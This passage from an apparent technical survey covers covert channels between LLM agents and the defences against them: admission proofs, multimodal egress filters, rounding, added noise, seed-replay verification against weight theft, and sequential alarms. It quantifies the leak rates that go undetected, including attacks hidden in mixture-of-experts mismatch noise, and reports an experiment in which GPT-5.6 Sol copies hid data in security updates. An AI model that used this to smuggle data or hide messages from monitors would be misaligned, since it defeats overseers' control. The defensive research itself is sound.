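The fixed format did best on every measure, so restricting messages does not always make them less useful. Agents may make fewer mistakes when they fill in a form. Paraphrasing removed less than a quarter of the decoder's advantage. The audit let every message through, so it had no effect.

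A fixed format alone brought the measured advantage to zero, so these tests show little about what the proofs add. Tailor argues that the proofs are valuable because they resist senders who adapt and show that the checks took place.

Requiring a proof for every message caused a median delay of 27.5 seconds per turn, nearly all of it spent producing the proof, since checking one is quick. That delay would be tolerable in an overnight job but too long for a conversation. Tailor's faster version still checks every message but requires a proof on only about one turn in six. The median delay on the other turns was 0.327 milliseconds.

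Spot checks can miss violations. If a fraction f of the admitted messages is invalid and an auditor examines m of them at random, the chance of finding at least one invalid message is 1 − (1−f)ᵐ. If 5% are invalid, the auditor needs to examine about 60 messages for a 95% chance. Even with a proof for every message, the protocol was still weak against both large sets of acceptable plans and actions in the outside environment.

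### Filtering text, images and sound

An agent can hide far more data in pictures or recordings than in forms. The filter in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* handles text, images and audio, and measures all three in the same way. The paper comes from the company that sells the filter.

The benchmark consists of 15 working encoders, each with a decoder that tries to read the payload after filtering. Residual capacity is the mutual information between the bits that went in and the bits that came out. With a limited number of trials, chance matches can make a blocked channel look slightly open. To correct for this, the paper subtracts

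(r−1)(c−1) / (2N ln 2)

bits, where r and c are the numbers of possible input and output values and N is the number of trials. For single bits and 1,000 trials, the correction is 0.0007 bits.

For text, the default mode makes only changes that a reader should not notice, such as removing invisible characters and putting data fields in a fixed order. It also blocks recognisable passwords and keys. This mode flagged four text channels in every trial but left them completely open: spacing, repeated punctuation, the choice between synonyms, and blocks of encoded data. Full enforcement reduced the measured capacity of every text channel to zero, but it can also alter or block legitimate tables, long pieces of code and attached files.

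That zero applies only to the encoders in the benchmark. None of them used the language-model methods that reproduce the normal distribution of text exactly, and the filter's synonym step can merge only the choices its rules cover. An optional step, which the benchmark did not include, removes more hidden information by having a model rephrase the whole message. If that model is unavailable, the message is sent without being rephrased.

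### The image property that the filter could only limit

A sender who transmits a series of pictures can hide information by making some brighter than others. The filter limits this channel by moving each picture's average brightness to one of B fixed levels. Removing the channel entirely would require giving every picture the same average brightness, which would make a dark chart and a light chart equally grey. With B levels, one picture can carry at most log₂ B bits through its average brightness, or 3 bits with the default of eight levels, so ten pictures could carry up to 30 bits. Using only two levels lowers the limit to 1 bit per picture but distorts the image more.

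The order of the pictures can also carry information, up to 4.6 bits for four pictures. To prevent this, the filter sorts them by a digital fingerprint of their contents, and the paper counts this channel as closed. That claim seems too strong, because a sender who can slightly alter the pictures can change their fingerprints and so regain some influence over the order.

For audio, the filter removes frequencies outside the range of human hearing and sounds far quieter than the rest. It cannot reliably distinguish music from data played as audible tones. The overseer therefore decides at start-up which programs may sign images and recordings. The filter leaves signed files untouched and processes all unsigned ones, even if they are legitimate. If an attacker takes over a program with signing rights, any file that program signs passes unfiltered.

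The paper also tested message timing as a hidden channel. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of its capacity. Releasing messages at a fixed pace reduced the measured capacity to zero, but it makes users wait. Random delays are less of a burden but only reduce the capacity. The sender can also choose whether to send anything at all, which the paper counts as one bit that no filter can remove.

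### Rounding numbers

Probe scores and lists of activations have no synonyms, but they may contain more digits than the receiver needs. Rounding removes the extra digits, which lowers the log₂ K ceiling.

The earlier score between −1 and 1 could carry 7.65 bits in steps of 0.01. In steps of 0.5, it has five possible values and can carry 2.32 bits. The overseer can no longer tell 0.3 from 0.7, since both become 0.5. If a decision depends on whether the score is above 0.6, steps of 0.5 are too coarse, and the overseer should place the boundary between two levels at 0.6.

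In the multi-format filter's image tests, rounding failed when it was too fine. Each colour value is a number from 0 to 255. Rounding these to 128 levels destroyed data hidden in the lowest binary digit, but a decoder still read data in the next digit with 100% accuracy. With 64 levels, the decoder did no better than guessing on either digit, and no value changed by more than 2. Data in higher digits would still get through, and removing each further digit roughly doubles the largest change to a colour value.

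When the filter applied the coarser rounding to only a random half of the values, part of the channel stayed open. The decoder was right about the second digit 75.5% of the time, because it read the untouched half correctly and guessed the rest. At 75% accuracy, each hidden bit still carries 0.19 bits of information.

### Adding noise

Noise limits the information in a number to ½ log₂(1 + SNR) bits only if the monitor adds the noise after the sender has fixed the number and neither agent can predict it. The monitor also has to cap the size of the numbers, because otherwise the sender could drown out the noise by using larger ones.

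Suppose the monitor limits a score to between −1 and 1 and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The signal's power is then at most 1 and the noise's power is 0.25, so the score carries at most ½ log₂ 5, or 1.16, bits. The noise also distorts honest scores, and about a third of them end up more than 0.5 away from their true value.

For the same loss of accuracy, noise is not clearly better than rounding at limiting hidden information. Rounding to steps of 0.5 causes a typical error of about 0.14 and limits each score to 2.32 bits. Gaussian noise of that size gives an upper limit of 2.81 bits. However, noise can push the limit below 1 bit, while the coarsest useful rounding still leaves two values, which can carry 1 bit. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 lowers the limit to 0.16 bits per score, but it also makes a single score almost useless to an honest receiver.

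Receivers can recover some of the accuracy by averaging. If the sender repeats the same score 100 times with fresh noise, the standard deviation of the average falls from 2 to 0.2. The overseer must therefore count every repetition, and the limit for 100 scores is 16 bits. (A later section deals with leaks over many messages.)

Both methods can lower the firm limit of 1,024 bits for the vector of 64 numbers discussed earlier. Rounding each number to four levels lowers it to 128 bits, whatever the receiver can predict. Capping the numbers and adding noise as strong as the largest permitted signal lowers it to 32 bits. Identifying 10 active features among 10,000 takes 111 bits, so the 32-bit limit prevents any receiver from identifying them, including an honest one that needs them.

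## Checking text by replaying the model

An overseer with a trusted copy of the model can check whether the model would have written a given text. Unlike paraphrasing, canonical forms and rounding, this leaves the text unchanged. A language model picks each token partly at random, and the hiding methods that use a text's full entropy put their payload in those random picks. The randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. If the overseer fixes and records the seed, the trusted copy can recompute which token should have appeared at each point, which leaves a sender almost no free choice of wording.

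### Sampling with a known seed

Suppose a model has written "The test was" in a summary, and it assigns probabilities of 50% to "successful", 30% to "completed" and 20% to "finished" as the next token. To anyone without the seed, this choice has 1.49 bits of entropy.

Most serving software chooses each token by Gumbel-max sampling. It takes the model's raw score for each token, called a logit (here, the natural logarithm of the probability), and adds a separate random number generated from the seed to each one. It then outputs the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow a distribution that makes each token's chance of being chosen exactly equal to its probability. The table shows the calculation for two seeds.

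| Token | Logit | Random number, seed A | Total, seed A | Random number, seed B | Total, seed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| successful | −0.693 | 0.100 | −0.593 | 0.840 | 0.147 |
| completed | −1.204 | 1.350 | 0.146 | 1.350 | 0.146 |
| finished | −1.609 | 0.200 | −1.409 | 0.200 | −1.409 |

With seed A, the choice is "completed". A verifier who knows the seed gets the same result, so for that verifier the entropy of the choice falls from 1.49 bits to zero.

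By replaying the model, an overseer can catch senders that no test of the text alone can detect. The provably secure methods described earlier replace the server's random numbers with ones that depend on the payload, so a sender using them looks to a verifier like a server using the wrong seed. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a wrong seed can be detected in text from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their check reached an AUROC of 0.98 after 30 tokens and 0.9999 after 100. They designed it to test whether companies serve the model they advertise, and the text in this test contained no hidden messages.

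The verifier reads the finished response in a single pass and works out, at each position, which token the seed should have produced after the preceding text. It doesn't regenerate the response, because the two texts would diverge after one mismatch. Karvonen and colleagues note that reading text this way is often three to five times faster than generating it.

### Why honest replays disagree

With seed B, "successful" beats "completed" by only 0.001, so a tiny numerical difference could reverse the result. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. On a server, the order depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests it is handling.

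Such mismatches affect few tokens but many responses. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched, and that there were typically only two or three candidates for those that didn't. They also cite a test in which Qwen3-235B, with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs of the same prompt.

An overseer has to tolerate mismatches that occur even when the sender is honest, and a dishonest sender can hide information among them. Engineers are trying to eliminate these mismatches. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts how Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical outputs from Qwen3-8B in 2025 by making the calculations independent of the server's load. This reduced the server's output by about 61.5%, and a later version reduced it by about 34%. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, report a method that slows the model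 less, adding between 4% and 17% to the time per token.

Independence from load may not be enough for exact replay. *Vosti* (2026) found mismatches in the deterministic modes of two widely used serving systems, vLLM and SGLang. Its tests varied several conditions, including whether the model read a text in one pass, as a verifier does, or generated it token by token, as a server does. Detent may do better, because Xin and colleagues report that a training program using its calculations exactly reproduced the probability of every generated token. With exact replay and a seed the sender cannot influence, changing even one token would expose the sender. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary where servers and verifiers use different hardware or software.

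### Keeping model weights on the server

Rinberg and colleagues (2025) applied replay to the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In their scenario, an attacker has taken over the server that runs the model and hides the weights, a little at a time, in ordinary responses to an accomplice. A developer can cap most other traffic leaving a data centre, but the server still has to send responses. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) later tested and extended this work.

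In the proposed defence, a gateway logs every prompt, response and seed, and a separate verification server replays a random sample. This relies on several assumptions:

- The attacker has no other way to send data out, such as message timing.
- The verification server runs correct code and an unaltered copy of the model.
- The log is complete, nobody can change it, and every response belongs to a logged prompt.
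- The attacker cannot predict which responses the verifier will check.
- The attacker cannot choose or influence the seed.

Without the last condition, the attacker could try many seeds and send whichever response suited the payload, much as Pandey and colleagues' dishonest sender did. If the overseer assigns one seed to each prompt, only one response is correct. Replay should then catch that sender, even in the version that Pandey and colleagues' message monitors could hardly detect.

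In other respects, the assumptions favour the attacker, who may write the prompts and share the seed and the model's probabilities with the accomplice. The verifier needs to check only a small part of the traffic. If 1% of responses carry a payload, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. Whether the verifier recognises that payload depends on how much mismatch it tolerates.

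### The likelihood threshold and the bound

For each token, the verifier estimates the probability that honest numerical noise would have led the seeded sampler to choose it. When only two tokens are in contention, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues write this as

L = Φ(−Δ/(σ√2))

where Δ is how far the token's total falls short of the winner's, σ is the assumed size of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They use the threshold that Rinberg and colleagues recommend, ln L ≥ −5, which accepts any token whose total is within about 3.5σ of the winner's.

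In the three-token example, a σ of 0.1 means that tokens within 0.35 of the winner pass. With seed A, only "completed" passes, so the sender has no choice. With seed B, two tokens pass, so the sender can hide 1 bit. If σ is 1, all three tokens pass with either seed, and the sender can hide up to 1.58 bits. If the threshold is too loose, the sender regains the freedom that fixing the seed removed.

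If Aₜ is the set of tokens that pass at position t, a response can carry at most

Σ log₂ |Aₜ|

bits without failing the check. This is the log₂ K ceiling again, with K counting only the tokens that the verifier would accept, and it holds even if the receiver knows the seed. Most positions have only one acceptable token and contribute nothing to the sum.

Rinberg and colleagues measured this bound on four models, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and responses of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the maximum information could still get through, which would slow an attacker more than 200-fold. If a company's servers sent out 1 terabyte of text a day and all of it could carry stolen data, an attacker could steal a 1-terabyte model in about a day. At 0.5%, only 5 gigabytes of stolen data could leave each day, so the theft would take 200 days.

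The factor of 200 is correct, but it overstates the slowdown for a sender whose text has to look normal, because it is measured against the full choice of vocabulary, about 17 bits per token. At the much lower entropies that Pang and Bai measured for Qwen2 and Llama3, the theft would already take between 11 and 25 days without replay. The 0.5% bound is about 0.085 bits per token, so replay would slow this sender by roughly 8 to 19 times. That would still lower the limit for the 60-token summary in an earlier section from 90 bits to about 5, without changing the summary's text.

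The bound also varies with the text. In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (August 2026), Kezins measured a 146-fold slowdown for Qwen3-30B on ordinary prompts and 186-fold to 254-fold slowdowns for five other models. Unusual prompts cut the slowdown to between 60-fold and 118-fold. Kezins recommends adjusting the threshold to the model's uncertainty at each token instead of fixing it in advance.

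A tighter limit may apply when the receiver doesn't have the seed. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, only about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token, usually two. If the sender can use only those positions, the limit is about 0.02 × log₂ 2, or 0.02 bits per token. This limit requires that the seed is too long to smuggle out in one response, that the random numbers depend on the text so far, and that the sender doesn't have time to search through many possible responses. It also assumes the sender cannot make such positions more common, which Rinberg and colleagues leave as an open question.

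### Two meanings of a false positive

Rinberg and colleagues report a false-positive rate below 0.01%, but they define the rate in two ways. Their method labels a token safe if it passes the likelihood threshold. A token that fails is suspicious if it is among the model's top few choices before the random numbers are applied (the top eight in the main result), and dangerous otherwise. The figure of 0.01% counts only honest tokens labeled dangerous. Elsewhere, they count every honest token that fails the threshold, including suspicious ones. The main result allows up to 0.5% of tokens to be suspicious.

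Both rates are per token, so they add up over a whole response. At 0.01%, about one in 20 honest 500-token responses would contain a dangerous token, and at 0.5%, the average one would contain two or three suspicious tokens.

No overseer could investigate that many suspicious tokens one by one, but ignoring them would invalidate the bound, because a sender could then choose freely among the top eight tokens at every position and pass up to 3 bits per token. The overseer therefore has to detect when suspicious tokens become more frequent than honest noise would explain. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to combine the evidence.

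### Adding up evidence across responses

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' test, published in October 2026, combines evidence from one response to the next and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Between 41% and 87% of honest responses had at least one mismatch, depending on the model, so simply counting responses with a mismatch would not work.

The test instead depends on where mismatches occur. The margin at a position is the gap between the two highest totals, which is 0.739 for seed A and 0.001 for seed B. Roughly 10% to 40% of honest tokens failed to match at the narrowest margins, compared with fewer than 0.1% at the widest. A mismatch with seed A would therefore be much stronger evidence of tampering than one with seed B.

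The researchers set seven minimum margins. For each one, they used 125 honest responses to calculate a cautious upper estimate, q, of how often an honest response contains a mismatch with at least that margin. The evidence for each margin starts at 1, and every new response multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the response contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The test works like a series of bets that the server is dishonest, with λ as the stake. The stake depends only on earlier responses. It is zero unless mismatches have been more common than q, and it can never exceed 0.5/q.

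Suppose q is 0.1 and the stake is at its maximum of 5. A response with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and a response without one halves it. If the server is honest and mismatches occur exactly 10% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average.

The alarm sounds when the average evidence over the seven margins reaches 200. A theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that a fair or unfavourable series of bets starting at 1 has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching 200. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the chance that one of the estimates of q is too low. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, even if the overseer checks the evidence after every response for years.

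### What the test caught and missed

The researchers tried the test on two kinds of attacker. The first did not have the seed and sent between 0.10 and 0.18 bits per token. The test caught this attacker on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. The second knew the seed and could confine its changes to positions where honest mismatches are common. The table shows how often the test caught the second attacker within 250 responses, over 1,000 sequences drawn at random from the same 250 responses.

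| Model | Hidden bits per token | Sequences caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0069 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0182 | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0357 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0103 | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0258 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0474 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0096 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0238 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0464 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0068 | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0165 | 0% |
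| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0304 | 0% |

The test always caught an attacker hiding 0.0258 bits per token on Qwen3-32B but never caught one hiding 0.0304 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, because Qwen3-30B-A3B produces more mismatches even without an attacker. OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, and a small numerical difference may change which parts they use. Both had about three to four times as many of these honest mismatches per token as the other two models, including more at wide margins, so the attacker's changes did not stand out. Four models are too few to conclude that mixture-of-experts models are always harder to check.

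For Qwen3-32B at 0.0258 bits per token, the median alarm came after 85 responses, by which time the attacker could have sent about 1,000 bits. For Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.0304 bits per token, the attacker could send about 2,100 bits over 250 responses with no alarm. Stealing the 1-terabyte model at that rate would take about a year and a half, but leaking a small secret would take only a few responses. The next section discusses this problem.

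None of the honest sequences set off the alarm. For comparison, the researchers turned Rinberg and colleagues' classes into a simple rule that sounds an alarm at the first dangerous token. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed this rule themselves. It raised a false alarm on at least 98% of the honest sequences and missed every attacker who lacked the seed. Those attackers chose only tokens that the model already ranked highly, so their mismatches counted as suspicious but not dangerous. The high false-alarm rate is not surprising, because the honest test responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B contained about 70,000 tokens, and even a per-token rate of 0.01% would produce about seven alarms.

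The 1% guarantee holds only if the prompts, model, hardware and software are like those the overseer used to estimate q, and if the server was honest at that time. If users start asking for different kinds of text, or engineers update the software, the overseer has to recalibrate the test. The attacks also required the receiver to have the probabilities of the most likely tokens as well as the text. Some commercial services do not provide these probabilities, which would stop the attacks in this experiment but not every possible code.

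### Extensions and practical limits

Many services speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a verifier could replay this process but have not tested it. The server would have to record how it arrived at each token. Some versions of speculative decoding also accept any proposed token that is likely enough, which could leave a sender more choice of tokens.

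Replay also requires the model's weights, the full prompts and the seeds, so a developer can use it to check its own servers, but a customer of a closed model cannot use it. In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, Petrie and Mühlhäuser propose a way for parties who do not trust each other's hardware to use replay. One party's computers send all their traffic through a device that the other party controls, which records cryptographic commitments to the encrypted data. The first party must then show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts randomly chosen outputs well. The better the prediction, the less room there is to send out the results of undeclared work. The proposal includes a plan for a prototype but no measurements.

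### When the model itself is the sender

Replay can confirm that a text is what the model would have written from a given prompt and seed. It can't detect hidden information that the model itself puts in the text, because the trusted copy produces the same information and every token matches.

Replaying the model would not have flagged the security updates in Dineen and colleagues' experiment. Nobody had tampered with the software that picked GPT-5.6 Sol's tokens, so a verifier with the same prompt, history and seed would have reproduced the updates. Replay would also miss hidden information if someone had trained the model to hide it before the overseer made the trusted copy. A copy from before that training might reveal the change, but it would also disagree with the new model for many harmless reasons.

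Agents that can run programs pose a similar problem. An agent could use a program to hide a message in a paragraph and then copy the paragraph into its reply. The program's output becomes part of the model's input, so the trusted copy receives it too and predicts the same reply. To find the hidden message, the overseer would have to examine what the program did.

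## Why a few bits can matter and how small leaks add up

Replay, canonical forms and added noise all leave small leaks, often a few hundredths of a bit per token or per message. How much those leaks matter depends on how many messages the sender can send, how large the secret is, and how much harm a small part of it could do.

### Adding up a conversation

Suppose an agent sends messages Z₁ to Z_T, and S is a secret it might be leaking. The chain rule of information theory splits the total leak into one term per message:

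I(S;Z₁,…,Z_T) = I(S;Z₁) + I(S;Z₂|Z₁) + … + I(S;Z_T|Z₁,…,Z_{T−1})

Each term is the information one message adds for someone who has read all the earlier ones. If an overseer can show that turn t adds at most b_t bits given everything before it, the whole conversation leaks at most b₁ + … + b_T bits, even if the sender adapts each message to the ones before. Tailor uses this rule to add up the per-turn bounds from admission checks.

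The overseer has to take the earlier messages into account when measuring how much each new one leaks. Suppose the first message is a random bit, and the second repeats it if the secret is 0 and reverses it if the secret is 1. Each message alone reveals nothing about the secret, but together they reveal it. An overseer who measured the two messages separately and added the results would get zero, but the true total is 1 bit. The log₂ K ceiling doesn't have this problem because it holds regardless of the earlier messages.

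Small leaks from single messages can add up to a serious one when the secret stays the same. In the canonical interface that Pandey and colleagues tested, one message could reveal at most 0.028 bits about a private bit. If that bit is one patient's diagnosis, equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the routes, the bound on the total leak reaches one bit after 36 messages. If the sender misroutes 2.8% of incidents when the diagnosis is positive and none when it is negative, and the receiver can recognise a wrong route, the receiver can guess the diagnosis with 51.4% accuracy after one message and 82% after 36.

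### Why two rounds can leak more than twice as much as one

It is also unsafe to multiply the most that one round can leak by the number of rounds. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, each round has a new private fact, equally likely to be 0 or 1. Honest senders use a common message two times in three and a rare one otherwise, independently in each round. A dishonest sender has to match those frequencies exactly.

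In a single round, the dishonest sender's best strategy is to send the rare message only when the fact is 1, and then only two-thirds of the time. This leaks 0.459 bits. Over two rounds, the maximum leak is more than twice that amount, which would be 0.918 bits. It is 1.099 bits for a sender that learns the second fact only after sending the first message, and 1.394 bits for one that knows both facts from the start.

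The first of these senders gains because its second message can also clear up what the first left ambiguous. One time in three, the first message is the rare one, which settles the first fact, and the second message adds 0.459 bits about the second fact. Otherwise the first message is the common one, and the receiver knows only that the first fact is three times as likely to be 0 as 1. The sender can then reserve the rare message for one combination, a first fact of 0 and a second fact of 1, and use it in eight out of nine such cases. That message carries 0.730 bits about the two facts together. The total is

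0.459 + ⅓ × 0.459 + ⅔ × 0.730 = 1.099

A sender that knows both facts in advance can match pairs of messages to pairs of facts. The table shows one way to reach 1.394 bits, with probabilities given in thirty-sixths.

| Facts | Common, common | Common, rare | Rare, common | Rare, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

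In a single round, facts split half and half can't be matched exactly to messages split two to one, so a message can leak at most half of its 0.918 bits of entropy. The match improves when facts and messages are taken in pairs, and improves further with longer sequences. If the sender knows all the facts in advance, the average leak approaches the full 0.918 bits per round over a long conversation. A hundred rounds could therefore carry about 91 bits, while an overseer who multiplied the single-round maximum by 100 would expect 46.

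These results are consistent with the chain rule. For the sender that learns the facts one at a time, the second turn adds 0.640 bits given the first, so 0.459 bits is not a valid bound for that turn. The entropy of each message is a valid bound, and two rounds at 0.918 bits each give a limit of 1.837 bits.

### Monitors that check rounds separately

A monitor that looks at one round at a time can also miss patterns that are obvious across rounds. Pandey and colleagues describe an honest sender whose two message bits are independent coin flips and a dishonest one whose second bit always copies the first. Each of the dishonest sender's rounds looks normal on its own, but a monitor that compares rounds sees the two bits match every time instead of half the time.

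Comparing rounds helps most when a sender keeps repeating the same fact. If a sender encodes an unchanging diagnosis in every message, the hidden value is always the same. A monitor that knows the code would notice within a few rounds, because ten honest messages would all give the same value only about once in 512 conversations. But the sender can encode the diagnosis once and behave honestly for the rest of the conversation. Pandey and colleagues point out that the conversation can then have exactly the same distribution as an honest one, if honest messages depend only on the task and the diagnosis is unrelated to it. Comparing rounds may therefore not reveal a single leak.

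If the rounds are independent, a sender that matches the honest message frequencies in each round also matches them over the whole conversation. But rounds are rarely independent when agents have memory, so the overseer would have to check the distribution of whole conversations. With 17 possible messages and ten rounds, there are about two trillion possible conversations. The overseer couldn't measure how often each one occurs, so in practice it can either test for particular patterns or limit how much the channel can carry.

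### How long a secret takes to leak

A limit on the leakage rate protects a secret only for the time it takes to leak at that rate. The second-to-last column of the table uses 1.59 bits per token, the entropy that Pang and Bai measured for Qwen2, as an example of a channel without replay. The last column uses 0.0304 bits per token, the rate of the attack that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues never detected on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

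| Secret | Size in bits | Tokens needed without replay | Tokens needed at the undetected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no fact | 1 | 1 | 33 |
| An encryption key | 256 | 161 | about 8,400 |
| A terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion | 5 trillion | about 260 trillion |

Every secret takes about 52 times as long to leak at the lower, undetected rate, but this slowdown protects large secrets much more than small ones. The key would still fit into about 30 ordinary responses. A model writing 50 tokens per second in a single conversation would pass the key in under three minutes, but would need about 167,000 years to pass the weights.

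*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) classifies thefts of model weights by how long they take. The fastest finish before anyone can react, for example when 10,000 compromised servers each send one ten-thousandth of the weights. A theft that takes days or weeks gives staff a chance to intervene, and one that takes months or years may yield a model that is no longer worth having. A capacity limit helps by slowing the theft, and this works for weights because they are large and lose value with time.

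By the same reasoning, an overseer can protect a key by replacing it often enough, although a diagnosis can't be replaced. The number of bits the channel can carry during the key's lifetime has to stay well below the size of the key, since each leaked bit halves the number of keys left to try. The conversation at 50 tokens per second leaks about 1.5 bits each second, so even a key replaced every three minutes would not be safe. For a key that lasts eight hours, the channel's capacity would have to be well below 0.009 bits per second.

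### The Orange Book's limits

Computer security specialists set limits of this kind long before language models existed. The US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for evaluating secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book, included guidance on how fast a covert channel may carry information.

- A rate above 100 bits per second counts as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed.
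- A rate below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings.
- Where possible, a system should be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in ten seconds.

The guidance was a compromise because some slow channels were built deeply into the design of these systems, and slowing them further would also have slowed the systems for legitimate users. Recording when the channels were used would at least let administrators find a serious leak and respond to it.

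The token figures show the weakness of a single limit for all secrets. At the acceptable rate of 1 bit per second, a terabyte would take about 250,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take only 4 minutes and 16 seconds. Even at 0.1 bits per second, the key would leak in about 43 minutes, so an administrator who reviewed the records once a day would usually find the leak too late.

### The small message criterion

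Moskowitz and Kang (1994) argue in *Covert Channels* that capacity is the wrong measure for short messages, whatever the threshold. Capacity is a long-run average, so it describes how fast a sender can transmit a very long file but may not be useful for assessing the first few bits.

Their main example is a channel that carries one bit per use without error but takes twice as long each time. The first bit takes 1 tick of the clock, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and so on. After n uses, the sender has passed n bits in 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the capacity is

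lim n/(2ⁿ − 1) = 0

One channel with zero capacity can still pass a 4-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks. Another zero-capacity channel carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise after that. The two pose very different risks. The first would need about 10⁷⁷ ticks to pass a 256-bit key, while the second would leak 100 bits of the key in the first tick.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a small message criterion to be used alongside capacity. The criterion defines what an overseer will tolerate by the message's length in bits, the time it takes, and how accurately it arrives. They set no numerical limits because these depend on how sensitive the information is, but they suggest a stricter criterion for more sensitive information.

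The criterion should include accuracy because a noisy answer can still do damage. Suppose an overseer wants to prevent anyone from guessing a yes-or-no fact with more than 55% accuracy, when both answers are equally likely beforehand. By Fano's inequality, keeping the total leak to 0.007 bits or less guarantees this. This limit covers every message ever sent about the fact, so it is far stricter than any of the Orange Book's rates.

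Another of their examples shows that noise can greatly slow honest updates and still let a short message leak. In a shared database, an update goes through only if every user approves it, so a user with secret access can signal to a user without it by vetoing updates. The system can obscure the signal by making users veto at random. With 13 other users who each veto 20% of the time, the capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.03 bits per attempt. But if all 15 users veto at that rate, an honest update needs 28 attempts on average. A patient receiver can still learn one bit if the sender vetoes every update to signal 1 and none to signal 0. After 80 failed attempts in a row, the receiver can conclude that the bit is 1. If the bit is actually 0, there is about a 1% chance that all 80 attempts fail anyway.

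Moskowitz and Kang prefer a device they call the pump, which stores messages on their way to the secret side and confirms receipt after a random delay based on recent response times. They report that it makes even very small hidden messages hard to send quickly, without slowing the system when both sides work at similar speeds.

### Spending one bit on the most damaging fact

Schroeder de Witt's June 2026 note, which restates Lampson's problem for AI agents, extends the problem of short messages to bounds on leakage. Such a bound limits how many bits get out. Designers often treat it as a limit on harm too, which assumes that the sender will not choose the most harmful bits.

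The assumption is reasonable for an ordinary program that leaks data by accident, because nothing makes it more likely to leak a customer's credit rating than some random fragment of the record. But two capable agents may both know which facts about a customer matter most. Each can work out separately that the credit rating is the obvious thing to pass on, much as two people who have lost each other in a city might both go to the main station. They don't need the channel to agree on what to send, so it only has to carry the rating itself. Schroeder de Witt calls the task of preventing harm in this situation the strategic confinement problem.

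A single bit can also do harm by helping agents coordinate, without disclosing anything in particular. If two agents can follow either of two joint plans, one bit is enough to tell them which to carry out, even if the plans would take thousands of bits to describe. Schroeder de Witt traces this idea to Robert Aumann's 1970s work in game theory, in which a mediator coordinates players by sending each a short private recommendation.

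Schroeder de Witt accepts that this can be described as data compression, with the agents' common knowledge serving as a shared codebook, but argues that the choice of what to compress is what matters, because the agents can keep whatever does the most harm. Earlier work on measuring information flow also weighed leaks by their value to an attacker, but there the analyst chose the measure of value in advance, whereas strategic agents can choose the target themselves.

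### Three conditions for a capacity limit to limit harm

According to Schroeder de Witt, a capacity bound supports a conclusion about harm only if the overseer can also establish at least one of the following:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The agents lack the common knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

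The first condition is hard to establish for a language model, because nobody has a complete specification of how it behaves.

The evidence on the second is mixed. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models reliably settled on the same obvious choice in coordination games. In Dineen and colleagues' experiment, shared expectations helped copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with some topics but gave no clear advantage with others. The researchers chose the secret, so the experiment does not test whether agents would pick out the most damaging fact by themselves. Schroeder de Witt's note is an argument and includes no new experiment.

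Even if the second condition holds, it may not protect much. Suppose both agents could produce the same numbered list of 1,000 facts but had no shared view of which mattered most. The sender could identify one fact with about 10 bits and give its value with one more. Free text can easily carry 11 bits, but a channel that carries a few hundredths of a bit per message would need hundreds of messages to do so.

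The third condition is the only one an overseer can calculate, but it is weaker than it sounds. An evenly balanced yes-or-no fact has an entropy of 1 bit. A channel limited to half a bit in total would meet the condition, yet the receiver could still guess the fact with up to 89% accuracy. Schroeder de Witt says elsewhere in the note that limiting harm requires the channel to carry almost no information about the fact. That standard is safer. Rare facts also have low entropy. A diagnosis that applies to one person in a hundred has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so a sender that encodes many patients' records together could disclose everyone's diagnosis using an average of that much per patient.

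### Harms that need many bits

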